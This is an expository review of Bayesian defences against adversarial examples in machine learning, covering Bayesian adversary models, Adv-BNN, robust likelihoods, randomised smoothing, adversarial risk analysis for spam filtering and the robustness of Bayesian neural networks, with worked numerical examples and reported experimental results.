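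$$p_\gamma(\delta \mid x, y, \theta) \;\propto\; e^{\gamma L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)} \quad\text{for } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon.$$

The defender minimises her average loss under this distribution. At $\gamma = 0$ the attack is uniform noise, and as $\gamma$ grows it concentrates on the perturbations that cause the highest loss. The factor $e^{\gamma L}$ takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but it represents the attacker's goal rather than evidence he has seen.

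A loss that is linear in one dimension shows how quickly the attack sharpens. If the loss rises by $g$ per unit of $\delta$, the density is proportional to $e^{\gamma g\delta}$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $u = \gamma g \epsilon$, the mean attack, as a share of the budget, is

$$\coth u - \frac1u.$$

This is 31% at $u=1$, 80% at $u=5$ and 95% at $u=20$. At $u=1$ about 27% of the perturbations even lower the loss.

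When an input has many coordinates, a seemingly moderate value of $\gamma$ can leave the attacker almost harmless. For a linear loss and a maximum-norm budget, the formula applies to each coordinate separately, and $u$ is $\gamma$ times the loss that the coordinate can add on its own. Suppose an attack on an image of 784 pixels could add 10 to the loss, with every pixel contributing equally. At $\gamma = 1$, $u$ is about 0.013, and the mean shift in each pixel is 0.4% of the budget. For a mean shift of 80% of the budget, the defender would need $\gamma$ to be about 390. Training at $\gamma = 1$ is very close to training on uniform noise, which did not help the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues.

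Sampling from the adversary's distribution afresh after every change in $\theta$ would take too long, so Ding and colleagues update both at once. A set of candidate perturbations climbs the loss with random noise added at each step, and stays inside the ball. Meanwhile the defender descends the gradient of her average loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta L\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L, \nabla_\theta L\big),$$

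with both terms estimated from the current candidates. The second term is there because changing $\theta$ also changes which perturbations the adversary favours.

Ding and colleagues compared their method with training on FGSM attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the better of their two versions kept 95.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 98.9% for FGSM training. On CIFAR-10 it kept only 11.2%, compared with 43.7%, although it was more accurate on clean images (65.4% versus 55.6%). They conclude that their method is generally weaker than the standard one.

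Their settings probably explain much of this. They trained with $\gamma = 1$, and on CIFAR-10 the random noise in each step had a standard deviation of about 0.35, more than five times the budget of 16/255. The perturbations were therefore probably close to random, so the experiment reveals little about a Bayesian adversary with a large $\gamma$. It does show that a belief that spreads its probability too evenly gives poor protection against PGD.

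### Three earlier designs

Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, put distributions on both the attack and the parameters. They worried that a model trained against one worst case would fail against a stronger attacker than the defender had allowed for. Their method alternates between two random draws. Given a perturbed training set $\tilde D$, the learner draws parameters, and given the parameters, the adversary draws a new perturbed set:

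$$p(\theta \mid \tilde D) \propto e^{-L(\tilde D,\theta)}\,\pi(\theta), \qquad p(\tilde D \mid \theta, D) \propto e^{L(\tilde D,\theta) - \alpha c(\tilde D, D)}.$$

Here $D$ is the clean training set, $c$ is the cost of changing it, and $\alpha$ sets how much that cost matters.

Alternating draws of this kind, known as Gibbs sampling, produce a sample from a joint distribution if both conditional distributions belong to it. Arce and colleagues proved in 2025 that no joint distribution has both of these conditionals. For the learner's conditional to be right, the joint distribution must have the form $e^{-L(\tilde D,\theta)}\,\pi(\theta)\,g(\tilde D)$, where $g$ does not depend on $\theta$. The adversary's conditional would then require $g$ to contain the factor $e^{2L(\tilde D,\theta)}$, which does depend on $\theta$. The only exception is a loss that splits into one part that depends only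 on the data and another that depends only on the parameters, in which case the best attack does not depend on the model.

An example with two parameter values, A and B, and two data sets, a and b, shows the conflict. The loss is 0 when A is paired with a or B with b, and 1 otherwise, with everything else equal. The learner favours A after seeing a and B after seeing b, so her odds of A against B are $e^2$, or 7.4, times as high after a as after b. The adversary wants a mismatch, so his odds of a against b are only 0.14 times as high given A as given B. In any joint distribution these two ratios must be equal. The alternating draws may still settle into a stable pattern, but it isn't a posterior for a model that contains both beliefs.

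A conference reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* had asked in 2018 what joint posterior the sampler was meant to reach. Another reviewer saw little gain over the other defences in the plots, and slightly worse results at small budgets. Arce and colleagues criticise only the mathematics and leave open whether the algorithm is useful.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, kept the worst-case attack and replaced the single value of $\theta$ with a distribution. They maximise

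$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i+\delta, \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi).$$

The order of the minimum and the average matters. Suppose two networks are equally likely. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 under one perturbation and 0.9 under another, and the second does the reverse. Liu and colleagues allow the attacker only one perturbation against both networks, so the average log-probability of the correct label is $-1.20$. If the attacker could choose a different perturbation for each network, it would be $-2.30$. The single perturbation is the more realistic threat when the defender averages predictions over the weights. In practice, Liu and colleagues also multiplied the KL term by a factor of at most 1, which can make the prior weaker than Bayes' rule prescribes.

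Liu and colleagues reported that Adv-BNN was more accurate under attack than adversarial training, but *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) found that their attack was too weak. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.035, they had reported 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 31.1% for adversarial training, and 37.6% against 27.4% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. Their attack drew new weights at each PGD step and followed the gradient for that one draw, which can point in an unrepresentative direction. When Zimmermann averaged the gradient over several draws, Adv-BNN's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, while his own retuned version of adversarial training reached 30.6%. At twice the budget, Adv-BNN fell from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the 10.8% of adversarial training.

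Training Adv-BNN on the stronger attack brought it back to 31.2% and 13.4%. Zimmermann thought this advantage might come from the choice of settings. Liu and colleagues had expected the noise to cancel out over many steps and had found that up to 1,000 steps made little difference, but a longer attack evidently does not replace averaging. Zimmermann tested only STL-10, but the results on the other data sets came from the same kind of attack.

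The third design places the defender's belief on the attack budget. In Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, the attacker does his worst within a ball whose radius is uncertain:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} p(y \mid x+\delta, \theta)\Big].$$

Wicker and colleagues call this the robust likelihood. In their main experiments, the budget is zero with probability 25% and one fixed positive value with probability 75%, so the likelihood is a weighted average of the clean and worst-case probabilities. This is a direct way to state a belief that some inputs are unaltered. They describe the result as a well-defined probability, but they take the minimum separately for each label, so the values for all labels can add up to less than 1, as in the spam example.

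The average also gives the attack less weight than the stated belief suggests. Suppose the defender expects an attack three times out of four, and the correct label has probability 0.9 on the clean input and 0.1 in the worst case. The likelihood is then $0.25\times0.9 + 0.75\times0.1 = 0.3$. The clean input contributes three quarters of this and receives three quarters of the weight in the gradient. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give the attacked input three quarters of the weight.

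Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on the minimum by passing the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer. This also lets them certify some predictions. When they approximated the minimum with PGD instead, their digit networks resisted PGD attacks about as well, with around 80% accuracy for a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, but without such certificates.

### The 2025 experiments

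Arce and colleagues tested several attack channels on MNIST, using small Bayesian networks with two convolutional layers and a standard normal prior on every weight. The simplest channel takes one gradient step of the full budget and then adds Gaussian noise. A second, the mixture channel, adds only noise with probability 40% and otherwise takes a noisy one-step attack on one of three losses. A third uses another neural network, which learns to produce damaging perturbations while the classifier trains against it. All the test attacks below have a Euclidean budget of 2, twice what it takes to turn one pixel from black to white.

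| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, PGD | Negative log-likelihood, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 32% | 6% | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training, half clean | 87% | 44% | 14% | 14.9 |
| Noisy one-step, attacked only | 84% | 72% | 58% | 5.6 |
| Noisy one-step, half clean | 96% | 81% | 67% | 3.6 |
| Learned channel, half clean | 96% | 81% | 60% | 4.6 |
| Mixture | 97% | 86% | 70% | 2.9 |

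The gains come from what the defender assumed about the attack. The posterior over the weights can't account for them alone, because the undefended network had one too. The difference between 67% and 70% is within the variation across the three test sets, so there is no clear evidence that the mixture beats the simpler noisy channel under PGD.

The mixture model's probabilities under PGD are worse than its accuracy suggests. It gets 70% of the digits right, but its negative log-likelihood is 2.88, which is worse than the 2.30 a model would score by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. The mixture model must therefore be extremely confident in many of its errors. This is a serious weakness for a defender who wants to act on the probabilities, though much smaller than that of the undefended network.

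Arce and colleagues attribute the gap between 14% and 67% to the channel's randomness. Both models trained on half clean and half attacked inputs, using one-step attacks. Yet the adversarially trained model without noise resisted even the one-step attack only 44% of the time, and it lost nine points of clean accuracy that the noisy version kept. This looks more like a badly tuned baseline than a limit of worst-case training. Ding and colleagues reached 98.9% accuracy under PGD with one-step training on the same digits, though with a different attack budget and network, and they cite earlier work in which one-step training with a random starting point matched PGD training. Noise may therefore help mainly by making up for a weak training attack, which a defender could do without any Bayesian argument. A fairer comparison would train both models on multi-step PGD, one with the noise and one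 without.

The training and test attacks also overlap considerably. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution of attacks can protect a model against kinds of attack it was not trained on. But all their test attacks follow gradients within a Euclidean ball, and the training mixture already includes a one-step version of the attack that targets the model's uncertainty. Going from one step to fifty does test generalisation, since the mixture used a budget of only 1. It is a less demanding test than an attack of a different form, such as a rotation or a search that uses no gradients. Zimmermann's result is also a reason to repeat the tests with gradients averaged over many draws of the weights.

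In a regression test on the Wine Quality data, which relate a wine's chemical measurements to its quality score, PGD raised the undefended network's root-mean-square error from 0.75 to 15.2. The error under attack was 6.5 with adversarial training, 1.09 with the mixture and 0.90 with the learned channel. All three defences greatly reduced the error, but at this attack budget even the best did little or no better than always predicting the average score. Attacks cannot change that constant prediction, and its error equals the scores' standard deviation, which is a little under 0.9 on the original scale and 1 if the scores are standardised.

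The Energy Efficiency data, on the heating needs of buildings, give better support. The mixture's error under PGD was 2.9, compared with 8.6 for the undefended network and 2.3 for the mixture on clean data. On California Housing, the mixture had an error of 0.52 under PGD, worse than the undefended network's 0.43, though its negative log-likelihood was slightly better. The learned channel had an error of 0.41 under PGD, but its clean error was 0.33, compared with 0.20 without a defence. Adversarial training had an error of 1.69, almost four times that of the undefended network, which is another sign that the baseline was poorly fitted.

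## How can a defender reason from an attacked input back to the original?

A defender can train on simulated attacks and then apply the model directly to each input she receives. Alternatively, she can train on clean data and, at prediction time, infer which original $x$ could have led to the received input $x'$. For this she needs beliefs about the parameters and the attack, as well as a prior over inputs, which describes how common each input is before anyone alters it.

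### Averaging over possible originals

Arce and colleagues assume that an attack changes the input but not its true label, so the label depends only on $x$ and $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines the prior over inputs $p(x)$ with the attack channel:

$$p(x \mid x', \theta) = \frac{p(x' \mid x, \theta)\,p(x)}{\int p(x' \mid t, \theta)\,p(t)\,dt}.$$

The defender then averages her forecast over the possible originals and over the posterior:

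$$p(y \mid x', D) = \int\!\!\int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(x \mid x', \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,dx\,d\theta.$$

This formula uses the posterior over $\theta$ from training without updating it, because a single unlabelled input reveals little about the parameters.

Suppose $x$ is a single number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and the channel adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The precisions (one divided by the variance) add up to $1 + 4 = 5$, so the posterior variance of $x$ is $1/5 = 0.2$. The posterior mean is the average of 0 and the observed $x'$, weighted by those precisions. If $x' = 1.5$, it is $4 \times 1.5/5 = 1.2$.

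Suppose a linear regression has a known slope of 2 and error variance 1. A defender who treats the observed input of 1.5 as the original forecasts 3 with variance 1. If she instead infers that the original has mean 1.2 and variance 0.2, she forecasts 2.4 with variance $1 + 2^2 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. More training data can't remove the extra 0.8, because it comes from her uncertainty about the original input.

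Suppose the defender has a classifier that outputs "positive" when $x$ exceeds 1.3. The received value is above that threshold, but there is only a 41% probability that the original was, so she should answer "negative". If she also believes that the attacker tends to push inputs up by 0.5, her estimate of the original falls to 0.8 and the probability to 13%.

The correction adds error when nobody has altered the input. On clean inputs, the estimate $0.8x'$ has a mean squared error of 0.04, compared with zero for $x'$ itself. On inputs that went through the channel, the error is 0.20 for $0.8x'$ and 0.25 for $x'$. Correcting every input therefore reduces the average error only if more than 44% of them went through the channel. A defender who expects fewer attacks should assume a channel that leaves the input unchanged with some probability.

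### Randomised smoothing and purification

If the defender has no idea which inputs are common, she may choose a flat prior. Let the channel add independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ to each coordinate. The density of $x'$ given $x$ depends only on the distance between them, so under a flat prior the original has a Gaussian distribution centred on $x'$. With a single parameter value $\hat\theta$, her forecast becomes

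$$p(y \mid x') = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim N(0,\,s^2 I)}\big[p(y \mid x' + \xi, \hat\theta)\big].$$

Arce and colleagues show that this is the averaging rule of randomised smoothing, a defence that Cohen and colleagues described in 2019 and that also gives a certified guarantee against small perturbations. The defender adds fresh noise to the received input many times and combines the classifier's answers. The 2019 version counts votes, whereas the formula averages probabilities, and the two can disagree. If three noisy copies of a message have spam probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote is for spam, but the average is 0.43, which favours not spam.

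In the one-number example, the flat prior gives the original a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The probability that it exceeded 1.3 is then 66%, so smoothing reverses the answer. A flat prior describes images even less accurately. With 784 pixels and $s = 0.25$, a typical draw lies a Euclidean distance of 7 from the received image and looks like that image covered in static, but few real originals look like this.

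Purification uses a better prior over inputs but ignores uncertainty about the original. The defender uses a generative model of clean inputs to restore $x'$ to a single estimate $\hat x$, then classifies $\hat x$. Some methods restore the input without using the classifier, as Nie and colleagues did in 2022 with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Other methods use the classifier's gradients to guide the restoration.

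In Bayesian terms, purification puts all the probability on one original. In the regression example, the forecast is still 2.4, but its variance is 1 instead of 1.8, so the defender is overconfident. Purification can also change her answer. Suppose the original was message A with probability 40%, B with probability 30% or C with probability 30%, and only A is spam. If she restores the most probable original, she blocks the message, although it is legitimate with probability 60%.

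### Using the training set as the prior

The defender can avoid building a generative model by treating the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as the only possible originals. With $S$ parameter values $\theta_s$ drawn from the posterior, the forecast of Arce and colleagues is

$$p(y \mid x') \approx \frac1S \sum_{s=1}^S \sum_{i=1}^N w_{si}\,p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s), \qquad w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_k p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}.$$

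In a second version, the received input also updates the defender's beliefs about the parameters. Each $\theta_s$ gets a weight proportional to $\sum_i p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)$ instead of $1/S$. This only makes sense if the attacker knows something about the true parameters that the defender doesn't. If he has only copied her model, his choice of attack contains no new information about $\theta$.

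On the handwritten digits, the version that updates the parameters kept 81% accuracy under PGD, and the version with fixed weights kept 77%. Both beat the best training-time defence in the same experiment, but their clean accuracy fell to 89% and 87%. Their predicted probabilities were worse than a uniform guess, which has a negative log-likelihood of 2.3. Their negative log-likelihoods were 4.1 and 10.7 under PGD, and 3.5 and 10.2 even on clean digits.

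The bad scores are more likely to come from one training image receiving almost all the weight than from oversmoothing, to which Arce and colleagues attribute the lost clean accuracy. Smoothing moves a forecast towards equal probabilities, whereas scores this bad require very confident errors. With a Gaussian channel of variance 0.1 per pixel, an image at a squared distance of 50 from $x'$ has about 22,000 times the weight of one at 52, so the average amounts to purification with the nearest training image.

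The defence is also slow. To save memory, Arce and colleagues compared each input with a random sample of only 100 training images, or about ten per digit. A prediction still took 2.5 seconds, while the undefended network took 1.6 milliseconds.

### Simulating a spammer

Gaussian noise is a crude model of an attacker because it ignores the attacker's goals. Adversarial risk analysis derives the channel from those goals. *Adversarial classification*, by Naveiro and colleagues, applies this approach to spam filters, assuming that spammers can add words to their own messages but cannot alter legitimate mail.

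In the "meeting" example, the word appears in 10% of unaltered spam and 60% of legitimate mail. A spammer has just written a message without the word, and a filter trained on clean data gives it a 69% probability of being spam. The filter would give a message with the word a 14% probability.

The defender first writes down the attacker's decision. Let a delivered message be worth 1 to the attacker. Adding the word lowers his payoff by $c$, and he believes that it raises his chance of delivery by $d$. He adds the word if $d > c$.

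She knows neither $c$ nor $d$, so she gives each a uniform distribution. The one for $c$ runs from 0 to 0.8. She suspects he has a fair idea of how her filter works, so she centres the one for $d$ on the true difference of 0.55, with a range from 0.3 to 0.8.

Next she simulates his decision by drawing values of $c$ and $d$. In one draw, $c$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0.6, so he adds the word. In another, $c$ is 0.7 and $d$ is 0.4, so he leaves the message alone. Over many draws he adds the word 69% of the time, and she uses this frequency as her attack channel.

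The message now arrives with "meeting" in it. Of all spam, 10% contained the word from the start and another 62% ($0.9 \times 0.69$) acquired it, which makes 72%, compared with 60% of legitimate mail. The message is therefore spam with a probability of 54.5%. In general, the defender sums over the possible originals,

$$p(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_x p(x' \mid x, \text{spam})\,p(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

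and takes $p(x' \mid \text{legitimate})$ directly from clean data.

Finally, the defender picks the action with the higher expected utility. If both errors are equally bad, she blocks the message. In one setting used by Naveiro and colleagues, a correct decision is worth 1, delivered spam $-1$ and a blocked legitimate message $-2$. She then blocks only if the probability of spam is above 60%, so she delivers this message.

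This method needs a model of how spam and legitimate messages arise. Gallego and colleagues wanted a method that works with any classifier. Their defender infers the original from $x'$ and averages her ordinary classifier's output over the possible originals, as in the Gaussian example. In the "meeting" example, the original lacked the word with probability 47%, so the average probability of spam is $0.47 \times 69\% + 0.53 \times 14\%$, or 40%, and she would deliver the message even if both errors were equally bad. This average is too low because the formula leaves out the fact that only spammers alter messages, which means any altered message is spam. The formula is exact only if the attacker treats all labels alike.

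### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on the same 4,601 e-mails that Gallego Alcalá used, describing each one by which of 54 words it contained. The spammer could add one word, and he knew exactly how likely the defender was to block each version of his message. The table gives averages over 100 random splits of the data. The figures for clean mail come from Rios Insua and colleagues.

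| Filter and mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, clean | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, attacked | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, attacked | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

Both papers report that naive Bayes blocks 68% of legitimate mail, but this must be a misprint, because only 6.8% fits their accuracy figures.

Surprisingly, the defended filter does better on attacked mail than naive Bayes does on clean mail, mostly because it blocks less legitimate mail. The defender expects spammers to alter nearly all their messages, so she treats a suspicious message with no sign of alteration as probably innocent. In the "meeting" example, the ordinary filter gives a message without the word a 69% probability of being spam, while hers gives it only 41%. This gain depends on spammers behaving as she predicts, because a spammer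 who adds nothing now gets through. Naveiro and colleagues conclude that their method beats naive Bayes with or without an attack, but they tested it only on attacked mail.

The test also favoured the defender, because the simulated spammer's true gains and costs were the means of the distributions she had assigned to them. With two added words, her filter was 90.4% accurate on the same e-mails, compared with 72.4% for naive Bayes. On two other collections, accuracy was 82.4% against 53.4% (Enron-Spam) and 95.8% against 80.0% (Ling-Spam). Naive Bayes let through every spam message in both, while her filter let through 31% and 6% respectively.

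### When the defender can only simulate the attack

The sum over possible originals soon becomes too long to compute. Gallego Alcalá notes that the number of originals grows in proportion to the number of words $n$ if the spammer changes one word, to $n^2$ if he changes two, and to $2^n$ if he can change any of them. For 54 words, $2^n$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$. The defender can sample the originals instead of listing them all. In the one-word experiment, sampling half of them reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but sampling a tenth reduced it to 84.1%.

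For many attacks, the defender can run the attack but can't compute the probability $p(x' \mid x)$. In these cases, Gallego and colleagues use approximate Bayesian computation. The defender draws an original from a model of clean inputs and a label for it. If the label is malicious, she draws the attacker's goals and beliefs and works out his best attack. She keeps the original only if the result matches the input she received. The originals she keeps are draws from $p(x \mid x')$.

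Matches are rare when inputs have many features. If each feature matched independently with probability 0.9, an input with 12 features would match completely in 28% of trials, one with 76 features in about one trial in 3,000, and one with 784 features in about one trial in $10^{36}$. Each trial also requires solving the attacker's decision problem. Gallego and colleagues therefore accept near matches and compare only a few summary features, which saves time but makes the inferred distribution less exact.

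In their malware test, they compared the 12 most informative of the 76 features and let the attacker change one feature. Approximate Bayesian computation raised accuracy on attacked programs from 52% to 66%, close to the ordinary classifier's 68% on clean ones. A simpler defence that treated every program one feature away from $x'$ as an equally likely original stayed at 52%. Knowing how many features the attacker changes was evidently not enough without some idea of which ones. Here too, the defender's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

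For images, Gallego and colleagues gave up inferring the original input and instead simulated the attacker during training. The defender then only has to generate attacks, which is far easier than inverting them.

### Where to stop the regress

The simulated spammer needs a belief about the filter, and the defender based that belief on her unprotected filter. A spammer who knows she is defending herself would reason differently. Rios Insua and colleagues connect this problem to level-$k$ thinking, in which each player responds to an opponent who reasons one step less.

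In the "meeting" example, a filter that ignores attacks delivers mail with the word and blocks mail without it. A spammer who expects this filter adds the word. A defender who expects that blocks mail with the word and delivers the rest. A spammer who expects the second filter leaves the word out, and the best response to him is the original filter. So the defender can reason through any number of levels without settling on a filter.

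Rios Insua and colleagues end the regress with a diffuse prior, but a diffuse prior over the spammer's beliefs can imply an informative one over his actions. Suppose the defender has no idea what the spammer thinks of her filter, so she lets his estimated chance of being blocked be anything from 0 to 1, independently for the two versions of the message. With the same distribution for $c$, the simulated spammer now adds the word only 21% of the time. The message that arrived with "meeting" then has a 32% probability of being spam, so she delivers it. She should therefore check what rate of attack such a prior implies before relying on it.

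If the two sides meet repeatedly, the defender can learn how her opponent reasons. In work on reinforcement learning, Rios Insua and colleagues describe a decision-maker who puts a prior over several models of her opponent, including different levels of reasoning. After each move, she gives more weight to the model that predicted it.

### What an equilibrium assumes

A defender can end the regress by solving for a game-theoretic equilibrium. Suppose the spammer and the defender choose at the same time, both errors are equally bad, and the spammer gains more from a delivery than he loses by adding the word. In equilibrium, he adds it to $5/9$ of the spam that lacks it. The word then appears in 60% of spam, just as in legitimate mail, so it no longer helps distinguish the two, and every filter misclassifies half the mail.

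A defender who believes the rate is 69% blocks mail with the word and delivers the rest. If she is right, she misclassifies 44% of mail, which is better than the equilibrium result. If the true rate is 30%, she misclassifies 61.5%, whereas delivering everything would have misclassified 50% whatever the rate.

The solution concepts require different kinds of knowledge.

| Solution | What the defender must know about the attacker | What the two sides share |
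|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | His exact utilities and probabilities | Each side's utilities and probabilities |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | His exact utilities and probabilities | He sees her choice before he attacks |
| Bayes–Nash equilibrium | A distribution over his possible types | The same prior over both sides' types |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Her own distribution over his utilities and probabilities | Nothing |

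Rios Insua and colleagues present all four as assuming that the attacker maximises his expected utility. Gallego Alcalá shows that the 2004 model of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case of adversarial risk analysis in which the defender is certain of the attacker's utilities and beliefs.

Naveiro and colleagues compared their filter, which uses adversarial risk analysis, with a game-theoretic one that treats the spammer's beliefs as known. When the spammer's actual beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the two filters performed about equally well, unless the defender allowed for too much uncertainty, which made their filter worse. When his beliefs were further from the assumed ones, their filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% in every test. However, the spammer's beliefs in all these tests varied around the defender's central guess, so the results don't show how well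 the filter would work if that guess were poor.

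## Do Bayesian neural networks resist attack without special training?

The Bayesian defences described so far require the defender to model the attacker, either during training or when an input arrives. That would be unnecessary if an ordinary posterior over the network's weights, learned from clean data, already protected the network. Several early experiments on this question used faulty attacks, and in corrected tests Bayesian networks have misclassified attacked inputs about as often as ordinary ones. The early experiments had seemed to confirm that averaging over the weights cancels the gradients that attacks follow, and that the network becomes noticeably less certain about altered inputs. A theorem also supports the first idea.

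### How averaging could cancel the gradient

Pictures of digits make up a tiny part of the space of all images, because almost any random choice of pixel values looks like static. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) treats the real inputs as a smooth surface within that space. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, moving an input along it doesn't change the loss. Any remaining gradient must therefore be perpendicular to the surface, pointing into a region with no training data.

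Suppose a network's score is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and $x_2$ is 0 in all the training data. The data contain no information about $\theta_2$, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. If that value is 2, an attacker who raises $x_2$ by 0.5 adds 1 to the score. In a Bayesian network, the posterior for $\theta_2$ is the same as the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the average of $\theta_2$ is 0, so changing $x_2$ doesn't change the average score, even though each network drawn from the posterior is vulnerable on its own.

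Carbone and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. For any network that fits the data perfectly and has a gradient $v$ pointing off the surface, they show that another perfect network has the gradient $-v$. An uninformative prior gives equally good networks the same posterior weight, so they conclude that the gradients cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big] = 0.$$

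FGSM and PGD would then have no direction to follow.

In practice, the defender can average only a limited number of networks. Suppose there are 700 features like $x_2$, each with an independent weight of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker can shift every feature by 0.1. The attacker can change the score of one network by about 5.6, but the average score of 100 networks by only about 0.56, because averaging shrinks the typical weight by a factor of $\sqrt{100}$. If trained networks behaved like this example, averaging would make them much more robust.

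### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes unlimited training data, a very wide network trained to zero loss, the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can meet these conditions in practice, and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes to meeting them.

The 2020 argument also has a gap, because the existence of a mirror-image network doesn't guarantee that the posterior gives both kinds equal weight. If 70% of the probability falls on networks with gradient $v$ and 30% on networks with gradient $-v$, the average is $0.4v$ rather than zero. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by the same six researchers, says the earlier paper had only conjectured the cancellation, and proves it in a narrower setting.

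The new proof uses Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A Bayesian network with independent normal priors on its weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider. The proof assumes that real inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin, but it works for any number of training examples. It covers only the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The rest vanishes only if the network also has a small loss everywhere on the surface.

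In the simplest case, a Bayesian model does resist attack without special training. A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. A common similarity measure is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ is a chosen length scale. If all the inputs lie on a flat surface and an attacker moves a new input a distance $t$ perpendicular to it, every similarity shrinks by the same factor, $e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}$. A prediction of 3 becomes 2.65 at $t = \ell/2$ and 1.82 at $t = \ell$, but it never changes sign, so a classifier that uses the sign gives the same answer.

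Real images don't lie on a flat surface, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on a curved one if only nearby training points influence each prediction. They also note that only the average gradient vanishes, while individual networks still have nonzero gradients. An attacker therefore still has a gradient to follow when the defender uses a small, fixed set of networks.

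Even when the gradient is zero at the original input, the function can also be steep a short distance away, and a PGD attack that starts from a random nearby point can find the steep part. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, started their attacks this way partly because of the 2020 theorem.

### A warning sign in the first experiments

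Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey clothing images. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, and also used variational inference. The average gradient shrank towards zero within about 100 draws. Under PGD attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network kept 97% accuracy on digits, about the same as on clean ones.

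Carbone and colleagues also moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. In most cases this lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks did. On FashionMNIST, the variational network kept 91.6% accuracy under PGD but only 74.4% under random changes. They concluded that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. But the random changes were no larger than those PGD was allowed to make, so PGD had evidently missed many damaging perturbations, and the 91.6% reflected the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

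In a study of more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were also more robust to FGSM, the reverse of the usual trade-off. Variational networks did not show this pattern consistently. Bortolussi and colleagues later reported that Bayesian networks also withstood gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks. Uninformative gradients cannot explain why a gradient-free attack fails, but such an attack can still miss damaging perturbations.

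### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

Even if an attack changes the prediction, the defender might notice that the network has become unsure and refuse to act on it. She can split its uncertainty into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity of the input}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

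Here $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. The last term, the disagreement, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. If two networks both give a message a 50% probability of being spam, the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one network gives a probability of 100% and the other gives 0%, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is disagreement. An unfamiliar input should raise the disagreement.

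Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested whether a network's uncertainty could be used to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. They used dropout at prediction time, switching off random units and treating each resulting network as an approximate draw from the posterior. Only mutual information helped to detect the attacks. Most other measures did worse than guessing, possibly because the network's predictions were also uncertain for many clean photographs.

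In a second paper from the same year, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith combined five dropout models. With one model, a random attacked photograph had higher mutual information than a random clean one 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With all five, this rose to 77%. They also derived conditions under which an idealised Bayesian model has no adversarial examples. Carbone and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to check, because the network would have to respect every symmetry of the data.

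Carlini and Wagner had already found evidence against such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They examined one that measured how much a digit-recognition network's predictions varied under dropout. The detector caught 96% of the images altered by two simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms, and 75% of those altered by a stronger attack. But an attack they designed to evade the detector succeeded 98% of the time.

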